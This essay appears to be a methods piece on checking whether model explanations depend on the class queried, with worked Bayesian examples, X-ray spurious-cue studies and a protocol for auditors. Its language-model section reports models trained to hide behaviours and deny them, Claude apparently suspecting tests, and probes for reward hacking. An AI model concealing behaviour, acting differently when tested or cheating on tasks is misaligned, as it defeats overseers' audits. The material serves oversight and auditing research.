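Psychologists know this problem from test scores. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tests, explains that subtracting two highly correlated scores tends to increase the share of measurement error in the result. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't error. If two scores both have reliability ρ and correlate at r, the formula in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives their difference a reliability of

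(ρ − r) / (1 − r).

When two scores each have a reliability of ρ = 0.99, the reliability of their difference is 0.98 if they correlate at 0.5, but only 0.5 if they correlate at 0.98. The paper adds that differences can be reliable when the scores are accurate and their correlation is clearly lower than their reliability.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. Maps from the same network may share errors, which subtraction would cancel, and the contrast could then be more accurate than either map. One test is to repeat the subtraction after a tiny change to the picture that barely affects the logits. If the contrast jumps from the head to the body, it is mostly error. Gu and colleagues note that their contrastive maps always distinguish the classes but aren't always meaningful.

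### Hide the region and watch both scores

When the maps for A and B highlight the same region, changing the picture can show whether the evidence is really shared:

1. Hide the region and record how far the logits for A and B fall.
2. Do the same for several other regions of the same size.
3. Record the logit of an unrelated class each time. If it falls just as far, the region affects every logit and isn't specific evidence for A or B.
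4. Repeat with different fillings, such as grey, a blur or part of another picture, because the filling can affect the model too.

| Effect of hiding the shared region, compared with other regions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A and B both fall much further | The evidence is shared, and both maps are right about what supports each class |
| Only A falls much further | The map for B is wrong |
| Neither falls much further | Both maps are probably wrong |

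The last row has an exception. If two parts of the picture are each enough for the full score, hiding only one doesn't change the score, so it helps to hide likely substitutes together.

Even when two classes depend on the same evidence, the gap between their logits needs a separate check. In the earlier terrier example, hiding the head lowers both logits most, but only hiding the body makes the "poodle" logit the higher of the two.

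When the maps for labels A and B differ, we can check them by hiding each map's brightest region in turn. Hiding A's region should lower the score for A, relative to the score for B, more than hiding B's region does. Random noise that changes with the label would fail this check over many pictures, because the pixels it marks for A matter no more to A's score than to B's.

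## What can an audit conclude from an explanation that never changes?

An explanation helps an auditor check a model for a suspected fault only if it would probably have looked different in a model without the fault. Suppose a classifier sorts knee X-rays into "arthritis", "fracture" and "healthy". Most of the arthritis scans in its training data came from one hospital, which prints its initials in a corner of every image. An auditor suspects that the model treats the initials as a sign of arthritis and makes a heat map for "arthritis", which highlights the initials. Whether this should raise the auditor's suspicion depends on how often the method also highlights the initials in models that don't rely on them.

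### The same map with and without the fault

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of a fault after seeing the map = odds before × P(map | fault) / P(map | no fault).

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose the auditor at first sees a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the model relies on the initials, and can choose among three methods. All three highlight the initials in 80 per cent of models that rely on them.

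| How often the method highlights the initials in sound models | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion if the initials are highlighted | Suspicion if they are dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |

With the method in the top row, the auditor learns nothing from either result, so a map without highlighted initials isn't evidence that the model ignores them. Looking at more scans doesn't help, because a thousand ratios of 1 still multiply to 1.

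A query-invariant method's maps can still depend on the model, so its ratio isn't always 1. But the maps can't show which class the initials support. If the initials raise the "arthritis" score in a faulty model, they raise the "fracture" score in a copy with those two labels exchanged. The copy's map for "arthritis" is the original's map for "fracture", because both labels name the same output. With a query-invariant method, that is also the original's map for "arthritis", so the auditor sees the same map whether the initials count towards arthritis or fracture.

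### Uses for an unchanged map

A map that stays the same for every query can still support conclusions that don't depend on the query. Guided backpropagation often outlines the main object, so a developer could use it to crop pictures or to notice that a scan shows the wrong body part. It can also reveal differences between two models. For example, it highlighted only the espresso for a trained network but both pictures for a random one.

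An unchanged map also shows which inputs get past the early layers. If the initials are highlighted, those layers respond to them, so the model can't be sound because its early layers filter them out. This is usually weak evidence that the model is faulty, because sharp white letters on a dark background get through the early layers of most image networks. Suppose the map highlights the initials in 99 per cent of faulty models and 95 per cent of sound ones. If an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is faulty, finding the initials highlighted raises that only to 21 per cent. Finding them dark would lower it to 5 per cent, but wouldn't prove the model sound, because guided backpropagation drops negative signals and could miss initials that lower a score.

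### X-rays with a planted tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, begin with almost the same example, an engineer who receives a knee arthritis model that relies on a hospital tag. To compare explanations of models with and without such a fault, they added misleading cues to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, such as the tag "MGH", which they put on every hand X-ray from a child before puberty.

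They then added each cue to pictures without it and counted how many switched to the matching class. They called a model faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue and class. The table uses the structural similarity index to compare maps of tagged scans with an ideal map that marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

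| Method | Hand, faulty model | Hand, sound model | Knee, faulty model | Knee, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Guided backpropagation marked the tag best in the faulty models, even though it mostly ignores the class, but it also marked the tag most in the sound models. An auditor needs a method that marks the tag more in faulty models than in sound ones. On the knee scans, SmoothGrad marked it almost equally in both. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked it slightly more in the sound model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71).

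The gaps for guided backpropagation, 0.20 and 0.13, suggest that its maps carry some information about the fault. We can't turn an average gap into a likelihood ratio without knowing how much individual maps vary. An auditor who sees a single map with a bright tag would also need to know how bright the tag looks in a sound model.

An auditor who already suspects the tag can test it more simply by adding it to other scans and checking whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their models. A map would be more valuable if it revealed a cue that nobody had thought of. To simulate an unsuspected cue, they compared maps from faulty and sound models on scans without the tag. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.75 on hands and 0.66 on knees, so the fault changed the maps little. For the other methods, it was between 0.32 and 0.39.

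Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. The lower similarities show that the maps differed, but two sound networks trained from different random starts might differ as much. An auditor with one model also has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from models with and without a cue, concludes however that some methods may detect unknown cues.

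Some cues have no location in the image to highlight. All the methods performed poorly with a blurred background, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about possible cues, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one. With no explanation, both got 4. The maps had some effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. Only participants who received a warning and saw TCAV scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept the user names, rejected it, with a median of 2. Participants who saw a list of the most influential training examples gave both models a median of 3, with or without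 a warning.

### People judging right and wrong predictions

An audit may also use explanations to decide whether to trust individual predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

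BagNet, one of the four methods, classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small regions of it. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with patches from training pictures. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a participant's approval.

| Pictures and method | Approved when the model was right | Approved when it was wrong | Ratio |
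|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

If 80 per cent of a model's predictions are right, a prediction has only an 81 per cent chance of being right when a participant approves its Grad-CAM map of a bird. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are less certain. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study didn't present these explanations the way the models use them.

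The main task resembled a query-swap test done by eye. Participants saw explanations for four classes on the same picture and tried to choose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong.

The second figure isn't necessarily a fault of Grad-CAM, because when a model is wrong, a faithful map may well make the wrong class look convincing. A fairer test is to have participants identify which of the four classes the model chose. They scored 69.2 per cent on this when the model was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the scores fell to 48.0 and 35.6 per cent.

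Williamson and colleagues cite this study as a sign that explanations are insensitive to the class. The BagNet result on birds supports them. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest map, yet participants identified that class only 50.4 per cent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that the four maps look similar to people. The Grad-CAM results on birds are evidence against insensitivity, since participants couldn't have reached 71 per cent if the four maps had looked the same.

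### Audits of language models

Recent audits of language models often compare an auditor who has a tool with one who doesn't. This comparison shows whether the tool helps the auditor find a fault, but not how often it would suggest a fault in a model that has none.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent.

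Tools that read or change activations helped less. In the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One tool, which adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent followed these leads. None of the 13 configurations added a random direction of the same length, which would show whether any disturbance of that size has this effect.

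Because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show what the agent would report about a model without one. With ten guesses, the agent can also include generic suspicions such as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure how often it guesses behaviours a model doesn't have, without new runs, by checking the guesses about each model against the behaviours of the others. For example, with ordinary chat the agent detected an implanted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. If it also guessed animal welfare in 6 of every 64 runs on other models, the likelihood ratio would be 10, but if it did so in 30, the ratio would be 2.

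The most convincing cases combine internal evidence with a follow-up. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an agent using ordinary chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance, questioned the model about policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16. The agent based its conclusion on the model's answers, so the feature descriptions didn't have to be right.

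Anthropic has audited Claude models before release using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive actions. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent.

The real conversations are a useful control because they show that the descriptions mention tests for some inputs and not others. But tests also read differently from real conversations, and a verbaliser could recognise a test from the text it recovers from the activations, even if the model under study didn't suspect one. A text-only control like the one Li and colleagues used would help. Auditors could give another model the same transcripts, without the activations, and ask whether Claude seemed to suspect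 a test. If its answers matched the descriptions, the descriptions would add little to what the transcripts already show.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Auditors with natural language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Auditors without them did so in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. Anthropic doesn't describe a control game with an unmodified model, which would have shown how often auditors name a motivation that isn't there.

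The descriptions sometimes invent details that aren't in the text, and Anthropic warns that claims about a model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way but harder to check. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek support from other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt among the methods used to check its case studies.

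Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need for monitors that read activations directly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes their written reasoning less useful for spotting problems. However, Lindsey says tools that translate activations into text aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

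### A protocol for auditors

An auditor can find out whether an explanation bears on the suspected fault in six steps:

1. Before computing anything, write down the query, at least one close alternative and one distant one, the similarity measure, and the result that would count as a failure.
2. Compute the explanation for the query and for each alternative on the same inputs.
3. Add a random query, such as a random direction of the same length.
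4. Repeat the original query on an untrained model and, if possible, on a model known not to have the fault.
5. Change the suspected cue or feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Make an equally large but irrelevant change for comparison.
6. Report the similarities beside the explanation, along with the reference level for different inputs.

The first step matters because an auditor who has already seen the maps can usually find a threshold that they pass. In one of their checks, Williamson and colleagues decided how small a leftover gradient would count as near zero before they looked at the results.

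For the knee X-rays, the results might look like this invented example:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Initials highlighted, "arthritis" | 82 of 100 scans |
| Initials highlighted, "fracture" | 81 of 100 scans |
| Initials highlighted, random direction in the last hidden layer | 80 of 100 scans |
| Initials highlighted, untrained model, "arthritis" | 77 of 100 scans |
| Rank correlation between maps for "arthritis" and "fracture" | 0.96 |
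| Rank correlation between maps of different scans | 0.20 |
| Scans that switch to "arthritis" when the auditor adds the initials | 3 of 200 |
| Scans that switch when the auditor adds other letters | 4 of 200 |

An auditor who saw only the top row would probably report a fault. The next three rows show that the method highlights the initials regardless of the class, and almost as often in a model that has learned nothing. The last two rows are evidence that the model doesn't rely on the initials. If 180 scans had switched instead of 3, the auditor could have reported the fault without the map.

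The same steps work for language models, with some changes. For a deception probe, the alternatives could be probes for obedience or for the conversation's topic, and the intervention could shift activations along the probe's direction. An untrained model is a poor control for a verbaliser, which was trained on activations from a trained model and may produce nonsense when given any others. A better control is a version of the model without the suspected fault, run on the same text.

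### Comparison with the 2026 checklist

The ten-item reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose already covers part of this. Researchers would state which output they are explaining, and whether they took absolute values of the map, clipped it or rescaled it before displaying it. They would also report a randomisation test, a measure of how well the attribution predicts the model's behaviour, a measure of stability, and the method's known problems.

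None of the checklist's ten items requires an explanation of a second output. One of its examples uses integrated gradients to explain an image classifier's predicted class. The example includes a passed randomisation test and two other scores, all of which a researcher could obtain without computing a map for any other class. A study could therefore complete every item and still present a map that would have been the same for every class. The simplest remedy would be to extend the item on randomisation tests so that researchers also report how similar the explanation is to one for at least one other output.

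In other respects the checklist goes further than the protocol above. For example, it includes the baseline, the number of samples and the random seeds, which another researcher would need to repeat the swap. But it covers only attributions, not probes, sparse autoencoders or verbalisers, which many audits of language models use.

### Do the controls cost too much?

Running every explanation again for an alternative query, a random query and an untrained model would take four times as much compute. This is a serious objection to using these checks with natural language autoencoders, which write hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic already considers them too compute-intensive to run on every token of a long transcript.

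An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how often a method's output does not depend on the query. In an audit with 100,000 explanations, running the three controls on 400 of them would add 1,200 explanations, or 1.2 per cent. With this sample size, the margin of error for any percentage is at most about 5 percentage points. The method may behave differently on unusual inputs, so the auditor should also run the controls on all the explanations that support the audit's main conclusions, of which there will usually be few.

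Including a sound model can also take little extra work. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times for each of 56 models and 13 configurations, a total of 11,648 runs. Adding the original Llama model would take 208 more, an increase of less than 2 per cent. Studies with people can be inexpensive too. One of the Grad-CAM studies by Kim and colleagues cost $70 for 50 participants, although designing such a study takes much more time and expertise.

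Probes suit continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. Developers don't need to run the controls for such a probe every time it runs. They can test it against other properties and random directions when they train it, and again whenever the model changes.

A sound model for comparison is harder to find when a fault arises during ordinary training, because every available version may have the fault. The auditor could plant a similar fault in a copy and check whether the explanation changes, but this may make the method look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely. The auditor can still use the explanation to decide what to test next, and base any conclusion about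 the fault on the results.
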